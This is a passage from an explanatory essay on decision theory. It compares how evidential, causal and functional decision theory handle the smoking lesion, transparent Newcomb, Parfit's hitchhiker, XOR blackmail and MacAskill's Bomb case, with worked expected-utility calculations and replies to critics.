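| Having decided to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because an agent who has decided to one-box would still prefer to end up taking both boxes. The same calculation, relabeled for the smoking lesion, makes smoking ratifiable and refraining unratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both Eells's and Jeffrey's procedures as ways of pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, so that she two-boxes.

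The verdicts now line up as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Refrain |
| EDT with the tickle defence or ratification | Two-box | Smoke |
| CDT | Two-box | Smoke |
| FDT | One-box | Smoke |

Ratification also requires that the agent could slip, meaning do something other than what she decided. If she is certain to do whatever she decides, deciding to one-box and then taking both boxes has probability zero, as does the reverse, so two of the table's entries are undefined. If she can slip, the result depends on what a slip would indicate. In the cosmic ray problem, only a ray can make her slip, so whichever amount she has decided to take, taking the other would mean a hospital bill. Both options are therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey's test doesn't favor taking the $100.

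### Why Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem confused

Eells objected that spelling out the smoking lesion problem in full requires the strange assumption that the agent chooses without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the criticism, and their own calculation needs this assumption. They think the problem is even more unfair to EDT than Eells suggested, because it gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If everyone in her world followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. For her probabilities to be accurate, she has to live among people who decide in some other way, and she must not know that she differs from them.

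FDT agents would make a suitable population, since they smoke exactly when they have the lesion. Their record misleads an EDT agent only if she thinks she decides as they do. If she knew that they followed FDT and she didn't, she would have little reason to take their record as evidence about herself.

In a discussion of FDT on the forum LessWrong, one commenter raises another objection, that a procedure disposed to smoke is no longer FDT, so it makes no sense to ask what FDT would do if it had the lesion. The two utility functions avoid this difficulty, because the lesion then changes what the agent wants without changing how she decides. They also make her ignorant of her own desires, which Eells found unrealistic.

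Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused", that an EDT agent can answer it with the tickle defence, and that philosophers should abandon it. They discuss it only for its historical importance. This weakens their case, because they earlier cite EDT's poor result on this problem as independent evidence that EDT is irrational. That evidence has to come instead from the cosmic ray problem and XOR blackmail, which they chose because they think neither defence helps an EDT agent there. The smoking lesion is still useful for testing FDT, which has to treat a lesion differently from a predictor.

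### Predictors who use nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp line between the two problems. He begins with predictors who don't model the agent's reasoning. One might only ask where the agent comes from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will find it hard to leave behind. Such predictors can do better than chance without representing the agent's decision function, so FDT presumably treats the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. But MacAskill thinks the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

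Nationality is a poor example for this purpose because people normally know their own. Suppose that half of the people who face the boxes are Scottish and half are English, that 80% of the Scots and 20% of the English one-box, and that the predictor fills box B only for Scots. The predictor is then right 80% of the time. If an agent didn't know her nationality, she would give a full box a probability of 0.8 conditional on one-boxing and 0.2 conditional on two-boxing, and EDT would recommend one-boxing. But an Englishwoman who knows she is English also knows that her box is empty, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT and FDT do. Her nationality has the same role as the craving in the tickle defence. Several people who replied to MacAskill said that two-boxing is the right answer here.

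His argument is stronger for correlates that the agent can't observe in herself. In those cases EDT recommends one-boxing and FDT may not, so a defender of FDT has to say that a predictor's accuracy isn't enough to justify one-boxing.

### Small steps from a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill then argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point. He imagines a physical process S, like the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. Now suppose that another agent puts the money in instead, after looking at S and seeing that it will make someone one-box. This looks like a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should make such a difference. He adds that the agent might understand only part of what she is doing, or nothing at all.

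In another version, he makes S itself more complex and agent-like in small steps until it is a full predictor. At some step FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could make that difference.

Heighn gives a good answer to the version with a go-between in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, replying that the go-between looks at the lesion and not at the agent's brain. If S is upstream of the agent's decision, so is anything that someone reads off from S, and FDT recommends two-boxing with or without the go-between. Heighn also considers a variant in which observing S is enough to infer the agent's decision procedure. This variant differs from the original if the go-between then works out what the procedure will output, because a different output would have changed her prediction.

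This also means that even a crude predictor's prediction can sometimes depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Suppose the predictor knows only that most people with S have one-boxed in the past. If those people used the same decision function as the agent and faced the same choice, their record depends on that output, and so does the prediction. One reply to MacAskill gives an example with Scots. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is part of why they and the agent two-box. In the hypothetical in which the agent one-boxes, those 10% might one-box as well. If the predictor fills the box whenever most Scots one-box, the extra 10% would change the prediction if 45% of Scots would otherwise one-box, since the total would rise to 55%, but not if only 30% would.

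Several replies to the step-by-step version point out that good decision rules often change their advice abruptly. Someone choosing between two hotels switches when one becomes a cent cheaper than the other. One reply supposes that the agent isn't sure whether she faces a lesion or a predictor. Let g be her probability that it is a predictor with 99% accuracy. In FDT's hypotheticals, box B is then more likely to be full after one-boxing than after two-boxing by 0.98g, so

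EU(one-box) − EU(two-box) = 980,000g − 1,000

The advice to her switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when g is about 0.00102. At g = 0.001 two-boxing is better by $20, and at g = 0.0011 one-boxing is better by $78. The value of each act changes continuously with g, so a wrong choice near the switch costs her almost nothing. EDT has a similar switch at a predictor accuracy of 50.05%, and CDT has one when the agent thinks there may be backward causation.

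But this answers MacAskill only if g rises gradually across his series of cases, and it may not, because an agent who knows every physical detail of S may have nothing to be uncertain about. If S either computes her function or doesn't, g goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. A tiny physical change then raises the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by $980,000, whereas the hotel-price example involves no such jump.

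FDT can avoid this result only if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that errors in a predictor's model leave the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". We can then read g as the share of cases in which a different output from the agent's function would have led to a different prediction. A predictor who asks only about nationality has a g of zero. As she adds a questionnaire about how people reason, a rough model of the agent and finally a full simulation, g can rise a little at each stage, and the formula above gives a smooth change in value.

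A summary posted under *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* (2020) proposes that a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that would survive if someone chose different source code for her. This gives the right results for nationality and the lesion, neither of which would change with her code. It also explains why a predictor who reads the code is different. The summary's author admits that the criterion is imperfect, since FDT should apply to humans too. The criterion also fits badly with the twin prisoner's dilemma, where choosing new code for one twin would not physically change the other, though under FDT their choices depend on each other.

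The graded reply therefore shows that FDT need not have an implausible jump, but it relies on a measure of dependence that nobody has yet defined in general. *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory* (2026) grants that FDT is underdefined and suggests replacing it with exactly defined variants. Any such variant must still assign a value of g to the half-refined predictors in the middle of MacAskill's series. With these payoffs, one-boxing is the better choice once g is slightly above one in a thousand, so FDT would recommend one-boxing, as EDT does, for all but the crudest of these predictors.

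## What each theory does with an observation

In the problems so far, the agent learned nothing relevant before she chose, so the x in the shared formula made no difference. Often she learns something first, for example by looking into a box or opening a letter from the predictor.

EDT and CDT agents condition on an observation before they build a hypothetical for each act, so their evaluation is *updateful*. An FDT agent's evaluation is *updateless*. She compares her options using the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and uses the observation only to identify which output of her decision function to set.

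### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An updateless agent may seem to ignore evidence, an objection MacAskill raises in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If he must choose what looked best before he tasted them, he has to order avocado, which is absurd.

Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, replies in a comment that the earlier probabilities are for judging *policies*, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. Suppose the chance of preferring avocado was 70% before the tasting, and that eating the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. "Always avocado" then has an expected value of 0.7, "always hummus" 0.3, and "whichever I turn out to like" 1. The last policy is the best by the old probabilities,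 and following it now means ordering hummus.

In ordinary cases, an agent who updates on an observation and then picks an act does the same thing as an agent who picks the best policy and follows it. The two can differ when someone else acts on a forecast of how the agent would respond to an observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is then the better method. An agent who chooses policies can always behave as if she had updated, since that is one of the available policies, but an agent who updates cannot always follow the best policy.

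In the version of FDT defined earlier, the agent sets her output only for the observation she has made and assigns probabilities to her outputs for other observations. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she selects a whole policy, and say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose two agents share a decision function. One sees a red light and the other a green light, and both win $10 if they press different buttons. If each thinks the other is equally likely to press left or right, neither has a reason to prefer a button, and they may both press left. An agent who selects policies can choose "left on red, right on green". The policy with the buttons swapped is equally good, but the shared function breaks the tie the same way for both agents.

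### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B *on seeing that both boxes are full*. As before, she is right 99% of the time.

Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. Under EDT she conditions on what she sees, and her act then gives her no further evidence about box B. Under CDT she also conditions on it, and her act can't change it. In both cases she compares

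EU(take both) = 1,001,000

EU(take only box B) = 1,000,000

and takes both. The predictor expects this of her, so she will usually find box B empty.

An FDT agent's graph has one variable for her output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends only on the first variable. The prediction determines whether she sees a full or an empty box, and so which output controls her act. She sees a full box, so she sets the first variable. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one.

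If she sets her output to one-boxing, the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and the agent gets $1,000,000. In the remaining 1% of cases she sees an empty box, and gets $1,000 with probability q. If she sets it to two-boxing, she sees an empty box 99% of the time and wrongly gets a full one 1% of the time. So

EU(one-box on full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

EU(two-box on full) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

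Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00", but this doesn't affect the result. One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 whatever q is, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

To evaluate taking both of the full boxes in front of her, she imagines a situation in which she probably sees an empty one. The result depends on her not conditioning on what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this problem includes the term OBS = full, but their calculation doesn't use it. If she did condition on seeing a full box after setting her output, she would again be comparing $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one.

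She has four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |

An FDT agent follows the first policy, and EDT and CDT agents follow the third. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT and CDT agents would commit in advance to taking only box B if they found it full, because the commitment raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making such a commitment is rational, so is acting as if one had made it.

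A causal theorist can reject this step, because only the commitment comes early enough to affect the prediction. MacAskill recommends assessing dispositions and acts separately. On his view, it can be best to be the sort of person who leaves the $1,000, even though leaving it is the wrong act.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information, arguing that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what she will do while blindfolded, she faces the original Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes. They find this alarming because economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. But this principle is most plausible when nobody else reacts to what the agent knows, and here the predictor does. The principle also doesn't distinguish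 FDT from CDT in this case, because a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold and so has no reason to buy one.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem with the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

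Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving $1,000 behind. Once an EDT or CDT agent has arrived, she gains nothing by paying, so she keeps the money. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her there. An FDT agent pays. If the driver is 99% accurate whatever the agent would do, the expected losses of the two policies are

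Pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest this is because death in the desert is a more vivid image than money in a box, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life.

If we think the agent should pay the driver because not paying would betray him, our intuition gives FDT little support. An agent who cares about being loyal to the driver has a reason to pay under any of the three theories, because she assigns lower utility to cheating him. *On Functional Decision Theory* uses the same idea to explain how CDT agents could resist blackmail. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. To test FDT, we have to imagine an agent who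 cares only about the money and her life.

### XOR blackmail

In the hitchhiker problem, EDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay. In XOR blackmail, only the EDT agent pays. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose she gives this a probability of 1%. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and says that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

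- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor is never wrong. Suppose the letter arrives.

An EDT agent conditions on the letter and then on each act. Given the letter, paying implies that she has no termites, and refusing implies that she does. She therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

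Before the letter arrives, her response to it is not evidence about termites. The two become correlated when she considers only the cases in which the letter arrives, because the letter depends on both. In those cases, she never both pays and has termites. Her observation is accurate, but conditioning on it gives her a misleading reason to pay.

A CDT agent also conditions on the letter, but then intervenes on her act, which doesn't affect whether there are termites. If she thinks she is as likely to pay as to refuse, the letter leaves the probability of termites at 1%. If she is sure she will refuse, the letter raises it to 100%. Either way, paying costs her $1,000 and doesn't get rid of any termites, so she refuses.

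An FDT agent sets the output of her function for the case in which she receives the letter. This changes whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites:

| Policy | No termites (0.99) | Termites (0.01) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

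The FDT agent also refuses, because refusing has an expected cost $990 lower than paying. Suppose she has termites and has received the letter. If asked what would have happened had she paid, she says the letter would not have come. A CDT agent says it would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, although this would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers questions about *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explains what the agent controls. Letter and termites can combine in four ways, and her policy determines which two are possible. If she would pay, she gets either a letter or termites, but not both. If she would refuse, she gets either both or neither. The probability of termites is 1% under either policy, so by paying she only arranges for the letter to come when her house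 is fine.

A policy of paying has an expected cost of $10,990 in the letter problem, as it did in the hitchhiker problem. A policy of refusing raised the chance of the million-dollar loss from 1% to 99% in the hitchhiker problem, but in the letter problem that chance is 1% under both policies. FDT therefore recommends paying the driver and ignoring the letter.

EDT does much worse in Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version. The agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the honest researcher asks for $100 million. The expected loss is $0.6 million for a policy of refusing and $100.2 million for a policy of paying.

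Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither the tickle defence nor ratification can help an EDT agent here. They are right about the tickle defence, because the correlation comes from the letter and would remain however well the agent knew her own motives. Whether ratification helps depends on what the predictor foresees. If the predictor foresees the act itself, including any last-minute slip, an agent who has decided to refuse would still rather pay, so only paying is ratifiable. If the predictor foresees only the decision, an agent who has decided to pay can be sure that she has no termites and would rather keep her $1,000, so only refusing is ratifiable. Their infallible predictor fits the first case better.

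A LessWrong entry calls the case the *termite dilemma*. In the entry, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail", since people don't normally use it for cases like this. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

### Six theories on one kind of graph

Unlike CDT, FDT is updateless and tracks logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues separate these features with their *mechanised* causal graphs. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has its mechanism as a parent, and the mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule.

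In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's decision rule influences her act and, through the predictor's mechanism, the prediction, which she sees before she acts. An EDT agent's act can therefore be evidence about the money in two ways, through its effects and through what it reveals about her rule. Conditioning on the full box removes the second, because she already knows the prediction. An FDT agent sets the rule and doesn't condition on the box, so her choice of rule affects the money through both the act and the prediction.

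An updateful theory, in their terms, selects an act and conditions on the observation, while an updateless theory selects a rule without conditioning on it. The agent has to make both changes, because if she selected a rule but still conditioned on seeing the full box, she would treat the box as full under every rule and take both boxes.

Either kind of theory can be evidential, causal or functional, which gives six combinations. In the table, U is utility, OBS is the observation, and a logical graph is one with arrows for logical dependence:

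| Theory | Quantity the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given ACT, OBS) | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(ACT), OBS), causal graph | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U given do(ACT), OBS), logical graph | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given RULE) | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
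| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(RULE)), causal graph | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | E(U given do(RULE)), logical graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories recommend one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, and none of the updateful ones does. FDT's recommendation in that problem is therefore not evidence that an agent's world-model needs logical variables. Updating makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the agent has nothing to observe. Only the two causal theories recommend defecting there.

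The two evidential theories give different answers in XOR blackmail. An updateless EDT agent conditions on her rule before any letter arrives, when the rule is still independent of termites. She therefore calculates the same expected losses as an FDT agent, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and refuses. According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless EDT seems to disagree with FDT only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because its model needs only probabilities, not a logical graph. If they are right, much of FDT's appeal comes from evaluating policies, which an evidentialist can do without hypotheticals about impossible outputs.

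### Changing a policy that someone has already predicted

The entry for updateless CDT raises a question about time. The predictor studied the agent yesterday, so if the agent changes her rule while deliberating today, that can't physically change the rule the predictor saw.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a problem called retro blackmail. A researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to modify itself. The researcher may then release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent would do best to modify itself to refuse, since the researcher could then predict the refusal from the original code.

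But the researcher bases his prediction on a copy, and nothing the agent does now causally affects what that copy would do. If the agent expects the copy to turn down the modification, it expects the virus to come anyway. Modifying itself to refuse would then only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent might pay $49 million to avoid the modification. They say that an updateless variant of CDT would also give in to the researcher, although it resists the ordinary form of this blackmail, in which the prediction doesn't rest on an earlier copy.

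Updateless CDT one-boxes in the table because the graph uses one variable for both the rule the predictor studied and the rule the agent applies now. If we split that variable in two, the earlier rule causes both the prediction and the present rule. Setting the present rule then removes the arrow to it from the earlier rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes. Likewise, if an experimenter assigned rules to agents at random, the assignment would affect the predictions only if the agents received their rules before the predictor studied them.

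FDT avoids the split because a mathematical function has the same output whenever anyone computes it. A causal theorist who wants to keep the single variable could instead say that the agent is asking which rule would have been best for her to have when the predictor examined her, which is a question with an ordinary causal answer. But the agent still needs a reason to follow that rule today, when following it can no longer have the effects that made it best.

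### Predicting the response to an observation

In some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B. These versions are incomplete because they don't specify what the agent sees.

Suppose the agent follows the fourth policy in the earlier table, taking both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. If the predictor expects one-boxing, she fills box B, and the agent takes both. If she expects two-boxing, she leaves it empty, and the agent takes only box B. Both predictions are wrong, so she can't be right 99% of the time about this agent. On a graph, the prediction influences the act through what the agent sees, and the act influences the prediction, so the arrows form a cycle.

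MacDermott and colleagues report that one author deals with this by forbidding agents to follow such policies. They prefer to make the prediction conditional, as Drescher's version does, so that the predictor predicts only what the agent would do upon seeing box B full. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty. The prediction is correct even though the agent then takes only box B. More generally, they say that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the agent's decision, which removes the cycle.

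A predictor may have to be right about something that never happens. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. An agent who would take both will usually see an empty one instead, so the predicted response usually doesn't occur. Similarly, in XOR blackmail, a predictor who sends no letter has still predicted what the agent would do on receiving one.

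### Blackmail and the bomb

Many critics think an agent should never act against what she can plainly see. Yudkowsky and Soares address this objection with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. EDT and CDT agents pay if they receive the demand. An FDT agent refuses, because in the hypothetical where she refuses, she would probably never have received it.

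If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $900, compared with $1,000 for paying. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after she receives the demand and knows that refusing will lose her $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would have an expected cost of $1,100, so she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, but refusing would still be cheaper at that rate.) Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she ignores information, because she would have set a different variable if she had seen something else. But this doesn't answer the complaint that she gives weight to situations she knows she isn't in. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for that person.

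In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. EDT and CDT recommend Right, and MacAskill says FDT recommends Left.

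As he states it, the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. One commenter points out that if it saw no bomb, it would obviously have taken Left for free. An agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so an updateless theory recommends Right. The objection therefore requires a predictor who considered what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* restates the problem this way.

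Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. The expected costs of the two responses to seeing a bomb are

Left: D / 10²⁴

Right: about 100

So FDT recommends Left if D is below about $10²⁶. If we value her life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Someone who thinks no amount of money could make up for such a death can follow FDT and take Right, but she would have to weigh ordinary small risks of death in the same way.

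MacAskill thinks that taking Left violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He says a version for near-certainty would serve his purpose too. The requirement also rules out one-boxing when the agent sees that the transparent box is full, and paying the driver after reaching the city. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject the requirement and needs a different reason to take Right.

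*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. This dependence explains why FDT recommends Left, but MacAskill already assumes it when he derives that recommendation. He disputes that it should matter to someone who can see the bomb.

In his comment on this point, Demski holds that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could happen. MacAskill's own description includes the error rate of 1 in a trillion trillion, so almost every agent who would take Left never sees a bomb and saves $100. On this view, the agent who does see one is like a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. But the gambler can no longer avoid his loss, while the agent can still avoid hers by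 paying $100. By Demski's standard, the best policy includes taking Left, but MacAskill can accept this and still deny that the agent should follow that policy once she has seen the bomb.

The commenter who asked what the simulation saw finds a version of the objection that works against updateless theories, at least for humans. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so she loses nothing by taking Right. If she is the real person, Right saves her life. An updateless theory can't represent this selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. Another commenter replies that even someone this selfish would have bound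 herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. But she made no such commitment, and the first commenter admits to having no argument against her taking Right unless someone can show that her selfishness is a mistake.

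## Which correlations should a hypothetical keep?

In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays because paying correlates with having no termites. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes even though doing so correlates with an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the first result to EDT's hypotheticals keeping too many of the correlations between an act and the rest of the world, and the second to CDT's keeping too few.

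Their case against EDT has three premises:

1. When an agent imagines acting differently, she should let another fact change only if some mechanism makes that fact depend on her decision.
2. Conditioning changes every fact that correlates with the act, with or without a mechanism.
3. Some facts correlate with an act although no such mechanism exists, as with the smoking lesion and the termites.

So do the premises of their case against CDT:

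1. When an agent imagines acting differently, she should let every fact change that depends on her decision.
2. An accurate prediction depends on her decision, because the predictor worked out what her decision function would output.
3. An intervention on the act leaves the prediction as it was.

Causal theorists accept the argument against EDT and take "mechanism" to mean a causal one. They reject the second premise of the argument against CDT because they think the prediction depends on what the agent was like yesterday, not on what she decides today. An evidentialist like Ahmed rejects the first premise of the argument against EDT because he sees no need to separate causes from symptoms. Saying that EDT keeps too many correlations and CDT too few therefore presupposes a standard for which ones to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares keep those with whatever depends on the decision function. Their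 diagnosis shows where FDT stands between the other two theories, but it persuades only someone who already accepts that standard.

The standard can also be hard to apply. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. To apply FDT, she first has to settle what psychopathy is. Soares and Levinstein say the most natural reading is that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The output of her decision function then helps determine whether she is one, so an FDT agent keeps the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, and doesn't press. They acknowledge another reading, in which psychopathy is a condition that partly controls what people do. It would then resemble the smoking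 lesion, and an FDT agent would drop the correlation.

### Hypotheticals that cannot come true

Suppose a CDT agent has taken both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. Asked what would have happened had she taken only box B, she says she would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares object that in her hypothetical, a perfect predictor errs at exactly the moment of her decision. The problem remains with a less reliable predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent is certain that she will two-box, then the predictor is wrong with probability 0.99 in her hypothetical for one-boxing.

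Their stronger objection is that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 even though the sum is still 7336.

Schwarz rejects this description of CDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine her decision function outputting one-boxing, and only the prediction stays the same. He adds that the theories of Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce never require supposing something impossible, and that even Pearl's plausibly doesn't. This is a good reply if "her decision function" means whichever function she happens to be using, since she could have used a different one. The hypothetical still includes a mistaken prediction, but such a mistake is possible. The charge of imagining impossibilities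 applies more directly to FDT, because a different answer to 6288 + 1048 is impossible.

It would be a mistake to decide the matter by counting impossibilities, though. Take an agent who is about to two-box, and who knows that box B is empty, that the predictor is infallible and that her function outputs two-boxing. She can't add "I take only box B" to this list without removing something:

| | Keeps | Gives up |
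|---|---|---|
| CDT | Box B is empty | The predictor is infallible |
| FDT | The predictor is infallible | Box B is empty, and her function outputs two-boxing |

Any hypothetical about an act the agent won't perform has to contradict some of what she knows. If a hypothetical is a tool for comparing acts, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, this contradiction is not a fault in itself. We still need a reason to give up one fact rather than another. Causal theorists hold the contents of the box fixed because the agent can't affect them. Functional theorists instead keep the predictor's reliability, because it is a lasting feature of the world and the agent is supposed to be responding to it.

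Another peculiarity of FDT's hypotheticals is that the agent may see something different in them from what she actually sees. To evaluate refusing a blackmailer, an FDT agent imagines a situation in which she probably receives no demand and so has nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that "if she did A, she would do A" is trivially true in English, so a hypothetical in which she doesn't do A can't describe what would happen if she did. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop all claims about what would happen if the agent chose the act, and say only that she should suppose that FDT outputs it.

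Schwarz says that if FDT did describe what would happen if an agent chose the act, it would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce conceive it. The label "causal" would then be misleading, and Hedden (2023) has proposed "counterfactual decision theory" for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes the theory's guiding idea to be that an agent should favour options that would have good outcomes if she took them. On that description, a functional theorist and a causal theorist disagree about which conditionals are true. Gallow (2024) maintains that the change of name is unnecessary, because counterfactual decision theory is a version of causal decision theory.

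Schwarz thinks ordinary English favours the causal theorist. If the box in front of you is empty and you ask what you would get by taking it alone, the natural answer is "nothing". He accepts that English also allows a backtracking answer when the predictor is very reliable. But facts about English can't settle how someone should choose, as Lewis's remark about the two kinds of conditional suggested.

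### Dominance

One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whether box B is full or empty, so it seems to dominate one-boxing, and many two-boxers consider this argument decisive.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of building hypotheticals has its own dominance relation. A causal theorist compares the acts while holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. A functional theorist instead holds fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's function, so with a perfect predictor, changing the output from one-boxing to two-boxing always costs $999,000. One can even define a version for EDT, where an act "dominates" if its conditional expected utility is higher, so that refraining "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. They conclude that dominance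 can't be a neutral test of the theories.

The EDT version of dominance is just expected utility maximization. The functional version is more interesting but establishes less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, two-boxing is better in the 1% of cases where she makes a mistake, so neither act dominates. FDT recommends one-boxing because its expected utility is higher.

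The same thing happens if we redraw the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels the columns "right prediction" and "wrong prediction" instead of "full" and "empty". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. CDT still recommends two-boxing, because in a causal hypothetical the agent's probability that the prediction is right depends on her act. If the box is already empty, for example, taking both makes the prediction right and taking one makes it wrong. According to the encyclopedia, dominance settles a problem if it applies to at least one accurate table of the problem.

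But that rule needs a restriction, because the student's table is also accurate. Dominance reasoning works only when the states are independent of the acts, and decision theorists have long disagreed about what kind of independence is required.

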